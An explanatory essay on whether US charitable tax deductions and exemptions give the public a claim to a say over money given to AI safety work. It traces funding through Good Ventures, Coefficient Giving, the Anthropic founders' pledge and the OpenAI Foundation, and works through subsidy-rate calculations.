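# Do tax breaks give the public a say over AI safety donors' money?

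## The claim that tax breaks give the public a stake in foundations

In the United States, wealthy donors can usually deduct charitable gifts from their taxable income, and charities pay little or no tax on what they receive and earn. Critics of private foundations argue that these tax breaks make donated money partly public, so the public should have a say in how donors spend it. They usually direct this tax-subsidy argument at the largest education and global health philanthropies, but it applies equally to donors who fund AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm.

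In 2025, for example, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems deceive and how they break under attack, secured more than $30 million in funding commitments. The announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), lists five main supporters: Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which is backed by an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. FAR.AI plans to use the money to expand its research staff from 15 to more than 30 and to start a team that works with policymakers in Britain, the United States and the European Union.

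According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who gives to the field, most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's comes from Jaan Tallinn, and Schmidt Sciences' comes from Eric and Wendy Schmidt. A critic of foundations would add that if any of these donors owed less American tax because they gave, the government lost that revenue, and other taxpayers arguably helped pay for a research program nobody consulted them about.

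The sums at stake are growing quickly. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the offering price. That is more than three thousand times what FAR.AI received. No one knows how much of it will go to AI safety, since charities in global health and animal welfare also hope for the money.

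### The argument in four steps

Critics rarely set the argument out formally. Written as numbered steps, it runs like this:

1. Tax breaks lower what a gift costs the donor.
2. The tax that the government forgoes is public money.
3. The public has a claim to a say over the use of public money.
4. Donors give the public no such say.

Therefore, donors owe the public an accountability that they do not now provide.

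The first step in the argument concerns two tax breaks. One of them, the charitable deduction, lets donors subtract a gift from their taxable income, so it is worth more to donors with higher tax rates. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University and the argument's best-known proponent, gave an example in Stanford News' *Stanford scholar addresses the problems with philanthropy*. Someone who pays tax at 40% and gives $1,000 to a soup kitchen saves $400 in tax, so the gift costs them $600. For someone who pays at 20%, the same gift costs $800, though the soup kitchen still receives $1,000.

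The other tax break is the charity's own tax exemption. A foundation pays only a modest excise tax on its investment returns, as Reich pointed out in an interview with Carver (2020), *State-Sponsored Empire Building*. So a donor to a foundation gets the deduction, and the endowment then grows almost tax-free for as long as the foundation holds it.

Step 2 takes the same arithmetic and adds a claim about whose money it is. Reich's essay in the Stanford Social Innovation Review treats the deduction as a "tax expenditure", the budget term for a spending program that the government runs by not collecting tax. On his figures, the federal government gave up more than $50 billion this way in 2016. Reich also retells a story about the financier George Soros from Mark Dowie's book *American Foundations*. Soros supposedly banged the table at a staff meeting and said that the foundation's money was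 his to spend as he liked. A junior employee answered that about half of it would otherwise have been in the US Treasury, and soon lost his job. Step 2 is about whether the employee was right. Some people do not regard private wealth as the government's to tax in the first place, so they think it is wrong to call the deduction a subsidy.

Step 3 is the moral premise. Reich mostly leaves it implicit in his essay and interviews, where he goes from observing that everyone pays to complaining that nobody can vote a donor out. It is also the vaguest of the four steps, because a "say" could mean anything from the right to read a foundation's tax return to a vote on its grants.

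Step 4 is a factual claim about how donors behave and what the law requires of them. Reich supports it in the Stanford Social Innovation Review by arguing that a foundation answers to neither customers nor voters, and hears little criticism from grantees who hope for another grant. The donor and the donor's relatives can make up the whole board. The law requires a foundation to pay out 5% of its assets and file a tax form every year, but doesn't require it to have a website, publish a strategy or evaluate its grants. When Reich wrote, fewer than one foundation in ten had a website.

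The argument needs all four steps. It differs from an older complaint that large foundations give rich people too much power, whoever pays for them. The Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations already had fierce enemies before Congress created the charitable deduction in 1917, so those critics could not have been objecting to the deduction. LaMarche's *Democracy and the Donor Class* recounts that one of them, Frank Walsh, who chaired a federal inquiry into industrial relations, called the foundations a menace to the nation's political and economic welfare. Reich makes both complaints but keeps them separate. He thinks the deduction favors the rich, and he thinks the very rich would have outsized power even without any tax advantages. A donor who takes no deduction may therefore avoid the complaint about tax breaks but still face the one about power.

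### Who makes the argument, and how strongly

Reich argued in a 2013 essay for *Boston Review*, "What Are Foundations For?", that money in a foundation goes untaxed twice, once when the donor gives it and again while it sits in the endowment. "We all pay, in lost tax revenue, for foundations," he wrote, in a passage that LaMarche quotes with approval. Reich (2018) extended the case to book length in *Just Giving*, describing big philanthropy as a way of converting private assets into public influence. His sharpest statement of the point is probably in his summary of the book for the Stanford Social Innovation Review, where he writes that donors "are subsidized to exercise a liberty they already possess." He still defends a role for foundations in a democracy.

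The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing think tank in Washington, is angrier. In *Gilded Giving 2026*, Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) write that taxpayers subsidize up to 73 cents of every dollar that an ultra-wealthy American gives to charity. Their main complaint is that the public has already paid for charitable work that is slow to arrive. They found that the median private foundation among the 144 with endowments above $1 billion paid out 5.1% of its assets in 2024, barely more than the legal minimum. In a talk of the same name, DeVaan (2026) observed that the tax benefit arrives up front while the money can take decades, or even generations, to reach a working charity.

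These critics could want the public to be able to do either of two quite different things, and much of the confusion around the argument comes from switching between them.

On the weak version of the claim, the public may set conditions on money it has helped to provide. Nearly all the critics' proposals are such conditions. Reich would set a minimum size for foundations, perhaps $10 million or $50 million, and limit their lifespan to about a century. He would also like them to report on their long-term plans and undergo voluntary peer review. Collins and colleagues focus on payout. They calculate that if the billion-dollar foundations that paid out less than 10% in 2024 had been required to pay out 10%, charities would have received another $23.4 billion.

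Foundations may fight even modest conditions. LaMarche, who oversaw roughly $3 billion in grants at two large foundations, describes a California bill, AB 624, that would have required foundations to report the demographics of their staff, boards and grant recipients. The bill would not have required them to fund or drop any project, but the state's foundations fought it hard. The ten largest eventually announced a multimillion-dollar program for groups serving minority and low-income people, which LaMarche likens to settling out of court.

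The strong version holds that the public should help choose the causes. LaMarche comes close to it when he complains that tax breaks put money that "could be democratically directed" beyond public control, though he does not propose that voters approve grants. Reich's plan for replacing the deduction is closer still. Every donor would get the same tax credit, say 25% of any gift up to a credit of $1,000 a year, so Bill Gates would get no more help from the state than anyone else. That would spread the power to direct subsidized money much more evenly. But each citizen would still choose alone, and no one would gain a vote on what the Gates Foundation does. Gates could still give away the rest of his fortune as he liked, without a subsidy.

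Reich's readers noticed that his proposed reforms were milder than his criticism of foundations. *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, a reply to his 2013 essay published in Boston Review, argued that the interesting question for the public is how to govern foundations. It also said it was unclear how much reform Reich thought foundations needed before a democracy could justify them.

Someone can accept the weak version and still find the strong one absurd. The weak version might require FAR.AI's funders to publish their grants or spend their money by a certain date. Under the strong version, taxpayers or their representatives would help decide whether the $30 million went to research on deceptive AI models, to malaria nets, or to work based on a rival theory of what makes AI dangerous.

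### The legal vehicles

So far "foundation" has meant any large donor. But rich Americans give through several legal vehicles, and the tax breaks and public duties differ a good deal among them.

Most organizations that people think of as charities are tax-exempt under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, and gifts to them are deductible. A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) charity that usually gets its money from one donor or family and makes grants to others. Because so few people control private foundations, Congress has imposed extra payout and disclosure requirements on them, along with rules against self-dealing, meaning transactions that benefit the donor or other insiders.

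A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, often one set up by a financial firm such as Fidelity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later. The charity, known as the sponsor, legally owns the money. An article in Fortune (2026) predicts that most people newly rich from AI will end up with one of these accounts, because they can transfer shares before their company goes public, take the deduction and decide later where to give. They can put off that decision indefinitely.

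A philanthropic LLC is a limited liability company that its owner uses for giving. It is legally an ordinary company, so it can make grants, buy shares in startups and pay for political campaigns from the same funds. The owner gets no deduction for putting money in, but may get one if the company later gives to a charity. Reich names Mark Zuckerberg, Pierre Omidyar and Laurene Powell Jobs as donors who set up LLCs, and he thinks they did so at least partly to avoid the transparency rules for foundations.

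A 501(c)(4) is a social welfare organization, a category that includes many advocacy groups. It is tax-exempt like a charity, but donors cannot deduct their gifts to it. In return, it can lobby without limit.

| Vehicle | Deduction for the donor | Required payout | Public disclosure | Freedom to lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Yes | About 5% of assets a year | Annual return, open to the public, with grants and large donors | Almost none; lobbying spending incurs a penalty tax |
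| Donor-advised fund | Yes, on paying in | None | The sponsor's return lists grants without linking them to donors | Limited; the sponsor may lobby only as a minor part of its work |
| Philanthropic LLC | None on paying in | None | No public return | No limit from charity law |
| 501(c)(4) group | None | None | Annual return, open to the public, without donors' names | Unlimited, if it serves the group's social welfare purpose |

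The payout column makes the requirement on foundations look slightly stricter than it is. Some of a foundation's running costs count toward the 5%, and DeVaan notes that these costs can include payments to family members who manage the foundation. A foundation can also meet part of the requirement by paying into a donor-advised fund, which has no payout requirement of its own.

A donor can also fall under more than one row of the table. Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for nonprofits and philanthropists, reports that some donors use a donor-advised fund alongside a foundation, an LLC or both. The name on a grant announcement may not show where the money came from. In a call for proposals on AI risks, Coefficient Giving tells applicants that the money might come from Good Ventures, the foundation that Tuna and Moskovitz started, or from any of more than 20 other philanthropists.

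### Which step each kind of donor puts in doubt

Step 1 is hard to dispute, because a donor who gives through a private foundation has normally taken the deduction. The disagreement is over whether forgone tax counts as public money (step 2) and whether paying part of the cost of a gift entitles the public to a say (step 3). The foundation can also contest step 4 in the weak version of the argument, because the payout rule and the public tax return are conditions the public has already set.

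With a donor-advised fund, steps 2 and 3 are again in dispute. Donors who use these funds have a harder time contesting step 4, because the accounts have no payout deadline and outsiders cannot match grants to the person who recommended them.

Step 1 of the argument may not hold for the owner of a philanthropic LLC, who got no deduction for putting money in and may never get one if the company spends it on investments or advocacy. It may not hold for a donor to a 501(c)(4) group either, since that gift is never deductible. These two vehicles also have the most freedom to lobby, so the tax-subsidy argument may apply least to the donors who can do most to shape AI policy.

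Donors abroad raise a further problem. Macroscopic Ventures, which the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects to give about $100 million to AI safety work in 2026, is a Swiss nonprofit. If a donor to such a nonprofit never owed American tax, step 1 fails for the American public. If another government gave the tax break, step 2 may still hold, but the public money and any claim to a say over it belong to that country's taxpayers.

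## Identifying the legal form behind an AI safety donor's money

A grant announcement usually names whoever chose the recipient, but someone else may have paid. For example, Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under human control, runs on a $36 million grant, and names Coefficient Giving as the funder. To find out whether taxpayers helped fund that grant, a reader has to identify the organization whose account the money came from, and then the donor who put it there.

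Identifying the legal form means finding out who advised on the grant, who legally paid it, who gave the payer its money, and whether that donor took a deduction and in which year. A foundation may make a grant in 2026 with money that its donor deducted in 2014.

### The documents

| Document | Who produces it | What a reader can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant database or press release | The adviser or the recipient, voluntarily | Recipient, amount, purpose, date | Often, which legal entity paid |
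| Form 990-PF | Private foundations | Every grant, total assets, names of large donors | Whether those donors used their deductions |
| Form 990 | Public charities, sponsors of donor-advised funds, 501(c)(4) groups | Grants above $5,000 to American organizations | Donors' names, and whose account a donor-advised grant came from |
| Securities filings | Listed companies, their directors and officers | The company's spending on charity, and insiders' gifts of shares | Often, who received the shares |

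The search for who paid the Redwood grant starts with the Form 990-PF of the Good Ventures Foundation, Tuna and Moskovitz's private foundation. If Redwood is on its list of grants, the foundation paid. If not, the grant may be listed on the Form 990 of the public charity or the 501(c)(4) group that also pay for grants on Coefficient Giving's advice. If it isn't on those either, the money most likely came from a donor-advised fund and can be traced only to the fund's sponsor. Redwood's own return doesn't help much, because a public charity reports its large donors to the tax authority but can remove their names from the public copy.

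Recent grants are hard to trace. Good Ventures' return for the tax year ending in June 2026 was due in mid-November, but foundations can get an automatic six-month extension. Readers may therefore have to wait until May 2027 to see a grant that Good Ventures paid in July 2025.

No public document fully answers the fourth question, since the donor's personal tax return is confidential. A foundation's return can show the value of the shares Moskovitz gave it, but not how much tax the gift saved him. The law caps each year's deduction at a percentage of the donor's income and lets the donor carry any excess forward for at most five years. Someone with enormous shareholdings and a modest income can easily give away more than they can ever deduct.

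Searching for a donor by name is also unreliable. The news organization ProPublica runs a free database of nonprofit tax returns. A search there for Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation can also turn up ProPublica's *Good Ventures*, an entry for a separate organization that filed a return in 2018 and is no longer on the government's list of exempt organizations. The database lists the OpenAI Foundation under its old name, in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. It is safer to search by employer identification number, which stays the same when an organization changes its name.

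### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that most of its staff work for two organizations that make no grants. Researchers typically work for Coefficient Giving Research, a nonprofit, while the people who investigate grants, recommend them and get the money to recipients typically work for Coefficient Giving LLC. The grants come from the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds, the public charity Coefficient Giving Advisors, and the Coefficient Giving Action Fund, a 501(c)(4).

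Whether the donor can deduct the money depends on which of these entities pays. Tuna and Moskovitz can deduct what they give to Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, but not what they give to the Action Fund. Gifts to Coefficient Giving Advisors are also deductible, though that charity mainly serves groups of donors who pool their money. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, an earlier account of the same structure, gives a fund against lead poisoning and one for economic growth as examples of this pooling.

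These organizations are legally separate, but the same people run several of them. Tuna chairs the boards of both the LLC and the research nonprofit, and Moskovitz sits on both. They are also two of the three directors of Good Ventures, which has no employees and relies on Coefficient Giving's staff for research and recommendations. So a critic who cares mainly about concentrated power has little reason to care which entity paid, but the tax-subsidy argument depends on which one did.

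#### Why it chose an LLC

The LLC dates from June 2017, when Coefficient Giving, then named the Open Philanthropy Project, separated from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Holden Karnofsky, a GiveWell co-founder who joined the LLC's board, explained the choice of an LLC in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization* (2017), writing that the project was "in principle agnostic" about whether an opportunity came with a tax break. It had already recommended an investment in Impossible Foods, which makes plant-based meat, and a contribution to the housing advocacy of Greater Greater Washington, a 501(c)(4). As a private foundation, it would have been less free to spend staff time on recommendations like these. Karnofsky could also imagine recommending donations to district attorney candidates who favored criminal justice reform.

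Choosing an LLC over a private foundation meant that donors could not deduct what they gave toward the project's running costs. Karnofsky judged that the flexibility was worth more than the deduction, which would have applied only to those costs, mostly salaries and rent. He expected the "vast majority" of recommendations to be eligible for 501(c)(3) money, and the project would direct those to Good Ventures or a donor-advised fund, as it had before. Those grants would therefore still come from money that donors could deduct.

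Some of the running costs may also have since become deductible. In its account of its governance, Open Philanthropy describes the research arm as a 501(c)(3) and says Tuna and Moskovitz cover the operating costs. Their gifts to the research arm would qualify for a deduction, but any money they pay into the LLC for grant investigators' salaries would not.

Karnofsky also pointed out that the LLC would stop filing nonprofit tax forms, although the nonprofits that paid the grants would still file theirs. He promised that the project would keep publishing its research and write-ups of many of its grants, but doing so is voluntary. If Coefficient Giving closed its grant database, Good Ventures' tax return would still list Good Ventures' grants, but readers would find it much harder to connect a donor-advised grant with Coefficient Giving.

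His expectation about deductible grants is now nine years old, and AI policy has since given Coefficient Giving more reason to fund lobbying. A partial check is to add up the grants on the Action Fund's Form 990, since no donor could deduct those, and compare the total with the grants that Good Ventures and the public charity report. This would miss investments and any political donations that Tuna and Moskovitz make in their own names.

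#### What Good Ventures' returns show

Good Ventures is the payer best documented in public records. The figures below are from ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, where the latest tax return covers the year ending June 2024.

| Year to June | Gifts received | Paid out for charitable purposes | Assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1,017 million | $151 million | $3.34 billion |
| 2021 | $270 million | $168 million | $4.38 billion |
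| 2022 | $170 million | $344 million | $4.00 billion |
| 2023 | $1,911 million | $338 million | $5.86 billion |
| 2024 | $801 million | $377 million | $7.94 billion |

In the latest year, the foundation paid out $377 million, which was 4.8% of its assets at the end of the year and 6.4% of its assets at the start. The law requires a foundation to pay out at least 5% of the average value of its investments over the year, and gives it until the end of the following year to do so. The payout was roughly 5.5% of the midpoint between opening and closing assets, a little above the 5.1% that Collins and colleagues found for the median billion-dollar foundation.

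Good Ventures received about $6.1 billion in gifts and paid out about $1.6 billion from the year to June 2013, the first covered by its returns, through the year to June 2024. With investment gains, it had $7.9 billion left. This is the delay the Institute for Policy Studies complains about. But the returns are more than two years old, and Tuna says she and Moskovitz are now approaching the rate at which they would spend down their fortune.

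She said so in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview whose introduction puts the couple's giving "through their foundation, Good Ventures" at more than $5 billion. That figure is hard to reconcile with the foundation's tax returns. Two more years at the 2024 pace would bring its payments to about $2.4 billion, less than half of the total. Either its grants have jumped since June 2024, or a large part of the $5 billion went through other vehicles and the interviewer used "Good Ventures" as shorthand for all the couple's giving. The second seems more likely, because Coefficient Giving lists donor-advised funds among its payers. If so, the tax returns, which are the best public record, cover less than half of what the couple have given.

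AI safety is also a minority of what Good Ventures pays for. OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* reports that it provided $203.4 million for international development in 2024, much of it for malaria and other infectious diseases. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, an entry in a commercial database for fundraisers, lists grants to AI safety groups taken from the foundation's tax returns, including $3.0 million to MATS, which trains new researchers, and $2.5 million to the Centre for the Governance of AI. Kindora dates both grants to 2026, but the MATS grant was for a cohort in the winter of 2024–25, so the return itself is a better source for dates.

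Money from other donors is a further complication, because each donor has their own tax position. Tuna told Stanford PACS that Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million in 2025 from people other than herself and Moskovitz.

### Anthropic's founders and employees

The Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity has no tax effect yet, because they would earn a deduction only when they transferred shares or cash to a qualifying charity. Pollard does not name a legal vehicle for the $112 billion. Each of the seven co-founders could choose a different one, including an LLC, which would earn them no deduction.

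Now that Anthropic is a listed American company, its directors and officers must publicly report gifts of its shares within two business days. The report gives the number of shares and the date, which determines the year of any deduction, but it need not name the recipient. Gifts that the founders made before the listing would not appear.

More is known about how Anthropic's employees give. Anthropic works with providers of donor-advised funds such as Daffy, and it matches employees' gifts of equity with its own Class N shares. An employee who gives through Daffy can deduct the gift when it goes into the fund. The match is a separate donation for tax purposes. It comes from the company, so any deduction for it belongs to Anthropic, which could use it only against taxable profits.

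The company's side of this appears in its accounts. Weinberg, in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reports that Anthropic disclosed a large non-cash charity expense to prospective investors before it listed. Such a figure tells shareholders what the gifts cost them. It doesn't tell anyone which causes the money will reach. (The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which is separate from both the match and the founders' pledge.)

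Most of the employees' giving has yet to happen. According to Pollard, many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. The deductions for those shares will therefore come in 2027 or later, and the grants could follow much later.

Tuna and Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic. A spokesperson told The New York Times that in 2025 they moved their stake to a nonprofit, which the spokesperson did not name, so that they would not profit personally. The tax treatment depends on the type of nonprofit. If it is a 501(c)(4), the couple got no deduction. If it is a private foundation, they could probably deduct only what they had paid for the shares, because Anthropic was not yet listed. If it is a public charity, such as the sponsor of a donor-advised fund, they could deduct the full market value, within the limits set by their income. If the recipient was Good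 Ventures, its return for the year to June 2025 or June 2026 will list the gift.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest fortune connected with AI safety belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, which is a foundation only in name. It is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On December 1, 2026, The New York Times reported from a new tax filing that the foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025. About $140.2 billion of that was equity in the company, and the other $26.8 billion was rights to more shares. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the report at length. The OpenAI Foundation is richer than the Gates Foundation or the Lilly Endowment, the country's biggest private foundations, but the Times notes that it "is not private."

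OpenAI's foundation is legally a public charity. Its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 is a Form 990, the version for organizations other than private foundations. To qualify under the test it used, a charity must normally get at least a third of its support from the public over five years. OpenAI reported 86.75%. That percentage is based on small sums, with $7.7 million in gifts from 2020 to 2024 and $1.2 million in interest and other investment income.

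Calling these gifts "public" may also be misleading. The test limits how much of a large private donor's gift counts as public support, but it counts gifts from other public charities in full. OpenAI excluded nothing under this limit, although $5 million of the $7.7 million arrived in a single year. Most of that money presumably came from other public charities, which can include sponsors of donor-advised funds, so one rich donor could have supplied much of it.

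This status frees the foundation from several rules. If it were a private foundation, it would have to pay out about $8.4 billion a year on its $167 billion in assets. In 2025 it gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. That comparison is a little harsh, because the foundation began 2025 with only $14 million and the company's restructuring was not complete until October. Its giving has also sped up, though it is still well short of $8.4 billion a year. IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same filing, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the past eight months and has paid out several hundred million dollars of it.

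A private foundation also can't normally own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, including any that insiders hold. OpenAI put the foundation's stake at about 26% in October 2025, not counting its rights to more shares. Private foundation status could therefore threaten its control of the company as well as its freedom to decide how much to pay out.

The foundation could easily lose its status as a public charity. The support test ignores gains from selling shares but counts dividends and interest as nonpublic support. Because the foundation has only $7.7 million in gifts, its public support would fall below one third of the total if its investment income passed about $15 million over five years. A dividend of just over 0.01% of the value of its equity would bring in that much. The foundation might then qualify under a looser version of the test or as another type of public charity,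 or it could raise more money from the public.

#### Deductions or exemption

Very little of the foundation's $167 billion came from tax-deductible gifts. Donors made such gifts to OpenAI in its early years, but even if these had reached $1 billion, they would equal only 0.6% of the foundation's present wealth. Nearly all of the rest comes from growth in the value of a company that investors paid to build. That growth was not a deductible gift, though a critic could fairly answer that the company would not exist without the early donations.

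The OpenAI Foundation's tax exemption matters much more, though mostly in the future. The government has not yet lost much revenue, because an ordinary company with the same stake would owe no tax on the increase in value until it sold shares. On a sale, that company would pay 21% federal tax on the gain, while the foundation will normally pay nothing. Because the foundation is a public charity, it also does not pay the excise tax that private foundations pay on investment returns. A tax-subsidy argument about the OpenAI Foundation should therefore focus on its exemption.

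Only part of the foundation's $167 billion is for AI safety. Its priorities include disease research as well as reducing the harms of AI. In 2024, before the restructuring, it made $7.6 million in grants. Its return describes some of them as support for AI safety and alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while others went to economic empowerment.

### Reading the tax position off the adviser's name

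The most common mistake in judging these donors is to infer the tax treatment of their money from the adviser's name. That inference can be wrong in either direction for Coefficient Giving. Stan's article calls it the "foundation" of its chief executive, Alexander Berger. This is normal journalistic shorthand, but a reader who took it literally would assume that the donors had deducted the Redwood grant and that the 5% payout rule applied to whoever paid it. Both assumptions would be false if the Action Fund had paid.

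Coefficient Giving's grant staff work for an LLC, but the LLC makes no grants. So the tax-subsidy argument may still apply, even though an owner gets no deduction for funding an LLC. If the money for Redwood came from Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz were entitled to a deduction when they funded the foundation, perhaps many years earlier. If a reader can't establish which entity paid, the tax position remains uncertain.

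## Calculating how much of a gift the tax system pays for

Once a reader knows which entity paid for a grant and who funded that entity, they can estimate the donor's subsidy rate, which is the tax the government forgoes for each dollar given. Critics often quote 73 cents as the upper limit for very rich donors. For a founder who gives away a large block of shares in an AI company, the rate may range from 3 cents to a little over 50 cents, depending mostly on what the founder would otherwise have done with the shares.

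### The method

A gift can reduce three federal taxes. The calculation takes them in order:

1. Income tax. Work out how much of the gift the donor can actually deduct, over all the years the law allows. Multiply by the donor's tax rate and divide by the value of the gift. Call the result *d*.
2. Capital gains tax. Take the difference between what the shares are worth and what the donor paid for them, multiply by 20%, and divide by the value of the gift. Call this *g*. Set it to zero if the donor would not have sold the shares.
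3. Estate tax. Multiply whatever is left of the dollar by 40%, the estate tax rate. Set this to zero if the donor's heirs would not have inherited the money, or if the estate is too small to owe tax.

Subsidy rate = *d* + *g* + 0.40 × (1 − *d* − *g*)

The second step does not apply to cash gifts. For a gift to a 501(c)(4) group, *d* is zero, though other tax relief may still apply. For money in a philanthropic LLC, *d* is zero until the LLC gives it to a charity.

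The first step depends only on tax rules and the donor's finances, but the other two also require a guess about what the donor would have done if they hadn't made the gift.

### What a donor can deduct in 2026

Congress changed several of the rules in July 2025. The current text is in section 170 of the tax code, which Athena Tax publishes as *§170 — Charitable, etc., contributions and gifts*.

The top rate of income tax is 37%, which married couples pay on taxable income above $768,700. From 2026, people in this bracket must reduce their itemized deductions by 2/37ths, so each dollar they give saves them 0.37 × 35/37, or 35 cents rather than 37. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions* (2026) gives the example of a married couple with $1 million of taxable income and $100,000 of deductions, who lose $5,405 of the deductions and pay $2,000 more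 in tax.

Even 35 cents is too high for many founders, because that figure applies only when the deduction offsets salary or other income taxed at the top rate. Long-term capital gains are taxed at 20%, so once deductions have offset any salary, a founder who lives mainly by selling shares saves only about 19 cents on each further dollar deducted (0.20 × 35/37).

A new floor also limits donors to deducting only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of their income for the year. Someone with an income of $50 million gets no deduction for the first $250,000 they give.

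The limits that matter most to founders are much older. The annual cap on deductions depends on the gift and the recipient:

| Gift | To a public charity, including a donor-advised fund's sponsor | To a private foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 60% of income | 30% of income |
| Listed shares held for more than a year | 30% of income, at market value | 20% of income, at market value |
| Unlisted shares held for more than a year | 30% of income, at market value | 20% of income, at what the donor paid |

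With the five-year carryforward, a donor has six years in which to use the deduction, and anything left after that expires.

The last row of the table can greatly affect a founder's deduction, because founders typically pay almost nothing for their shares. An Anthropic co-founder who gave shares to a private foundation before the company listed in November 2026 could deduct almost nothing, but could deduct the market price if they made the same gift after the listing. For unlisted shares given to a donor-advised fund, somebody has to estimate the market price, and a generous estimate increases the deduction.

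The market-price rule for private foundations stops applying once a donor and their family have given such foundations more than 10% of the company's stock. This limit is unlikely to affect Anthropic's co-founders, because all seven together own only about 9% of the company ($140 billion of $1.5 trillion at the offering price).

Section 170 also has an exception for private foundations that pass money on quickly. If a foundation distributes the full value of a year's gifts within two and a half months of the end of its tax year, its donors get the same tax treatment as donors to a public charity. Most large foundations do not operate this way because they exist to hold an endowment.

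### Where the 73 cents comes from

The Institute for Policy Studies used to put the maximum subsidy at 74 cents per dollar donated, for instance in *The True Cost of Billionaire Philanthropy*. Truthout's *Our Taxes Subsidize as Much as 74 Cents of Every Dollar Donated* quotes the calculation, which comes from two law professors, Roger Colinvaux and Ray Madoff. They assume the donor gives shares that cost nothing to acquire. Each dollar given saves 37 cents of income tax and 20 cents of capital gains tax. The estate tax would have taken 40% of the remaining 43 cents, or 17 cents.

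With the new cap of 35%, the same method gives

0.35 + 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.73

which is almost certainly how Collins and colleagues arrived at "up to 73 cents" in their 2026 report.

The arithmetic is sound, though the third term looks odd at first because it applies the estate tax to 45 cents when the donor has given away a whole dollar. If the donor sells a dollar of shares instead of giving it, 80 cents remain after capital gains tax, and the heirs get 48 cents after estate tax. If the donor gives the dollar away, the income tax saving of 35 cents stays in the estate, and the heirs get 21 cents of that. The gift therefore shrinks the estate by 45 cents but costs the family only 27 cents, and lost tax covers the other 73.

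The calculation's assumptions don't hold for every donor. The donor must have enough income taxed at the top rate to use the whole deduction, which rules out many founders. The shares must have cost nothing, which is nearly true for a founder but not for someone who bought in later. The estate must also be big enough to owe tax. The exemption is now $15 million for one person or $30 million for a couple, so a billionaire's estate owes tax unless most of it goes to a spouse or to charity.

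The least certain assumption is that the donor would otherwise have sold the shares. Very rich people often avoid selling, and if they hold shares until they die, their heirs can sell them without owing tax on gains made before the death. This rule, called stepped-up basis, costs the government $73 billion in 2026, according to official estimates in the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *JCT Projects Tax Expenditures Will Be $2.3T in 2026*. A donor who would have used this rule avoids no capital gains tax by giving, so the subsidy rate is 0.35 + 0.40 × 0.65, or 61 cents per dollar given.

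Critics do not always make this adjustment. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Say Hello to The Charity Reformer* uses the example of the investor Warren Buffett, who gave $4.1 billion of his company's stock to foundations in 2021 and avoided an estimated $819 million in capital gains tax. That is 20% of the gift, so the estimate assumes that the shares cost him nothing and that he would otherwise have sold them, although he is famous for not selling them.

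Madoff has since argued that the income tax deduction matters less to the wealthy than the capital gains and estate tax benefits. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How the Rich Use Philanthropy to Dodge Taxes* (2025), she puts those two benefits at up to 60% of a gift. She appears to have added the two tax rates, 20% and 40%. Under the method she and Colinvaux used earlier, the estate tax would apply only to what remained after the capital gains tax, and the total would be 52% (0.20 + 0.40 × 0.80). But she is right that these benefits can be large for someone who gets almost nothing from the deduction.

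The 73-cent figure can also be too low. It leaves out a 3.8% federal surtax on high earners' investment income, which would bring the total to about 75 cents. State income taxes could add more, especially in California, where many AI founders live.

### A founder who gives $1 billion

Suppose a founder has an income of $50 million a year, all taxed at the top rate, and gives $1 billion of listed shares to a public charity. The founder can deduct up to 30% of income, or $15 million, each year. That comes to $90 million over six years, and the other $910 million expires unused. At 35%, the deduction saves the founder $31.5 million in tax, or about 3% of the gift. The floor reduces the deduction by $250,000 each year, which lowers the total saving to $31.0 million.

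If the shares go to a private foundation, the limit drops to $10 million a year and the saving to about $20 million, or 2% of the gift.

The founder could do better by giving more slowly. A gift of $15 million every year would earn nearly the full 35 cents on the dollar, although it would take 67 years to give away the billion. The founder would need an income of about $560 million a year to deduct the whole billion within six years.

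Capital gains tax and estate tax can raise the subsidy rate considerably. The table compares this founder with a donor who can deduct the full value of a gift of shares with a cost basis of zero. It assumes that any income tax saving goes wherever the shares would have gone if the donor had not given them away.

| What the donor would otherwise have done with the shares | Donor who can deduct everything | Founder with $50 million income |
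|---|---|---|
| Kept them until death and left them to charity | 35 cents | 3 cents |
| Sold them and spent the money | 55 cents | 23 cents |
| Kept them until death and left them to heirs | 61 cents | 42 cents |
| Sold them and left the proceeds to heirs | 73 cents | 54 cents |

For the founder's $1 billion gift, that is a range from $31 million to $539 million.

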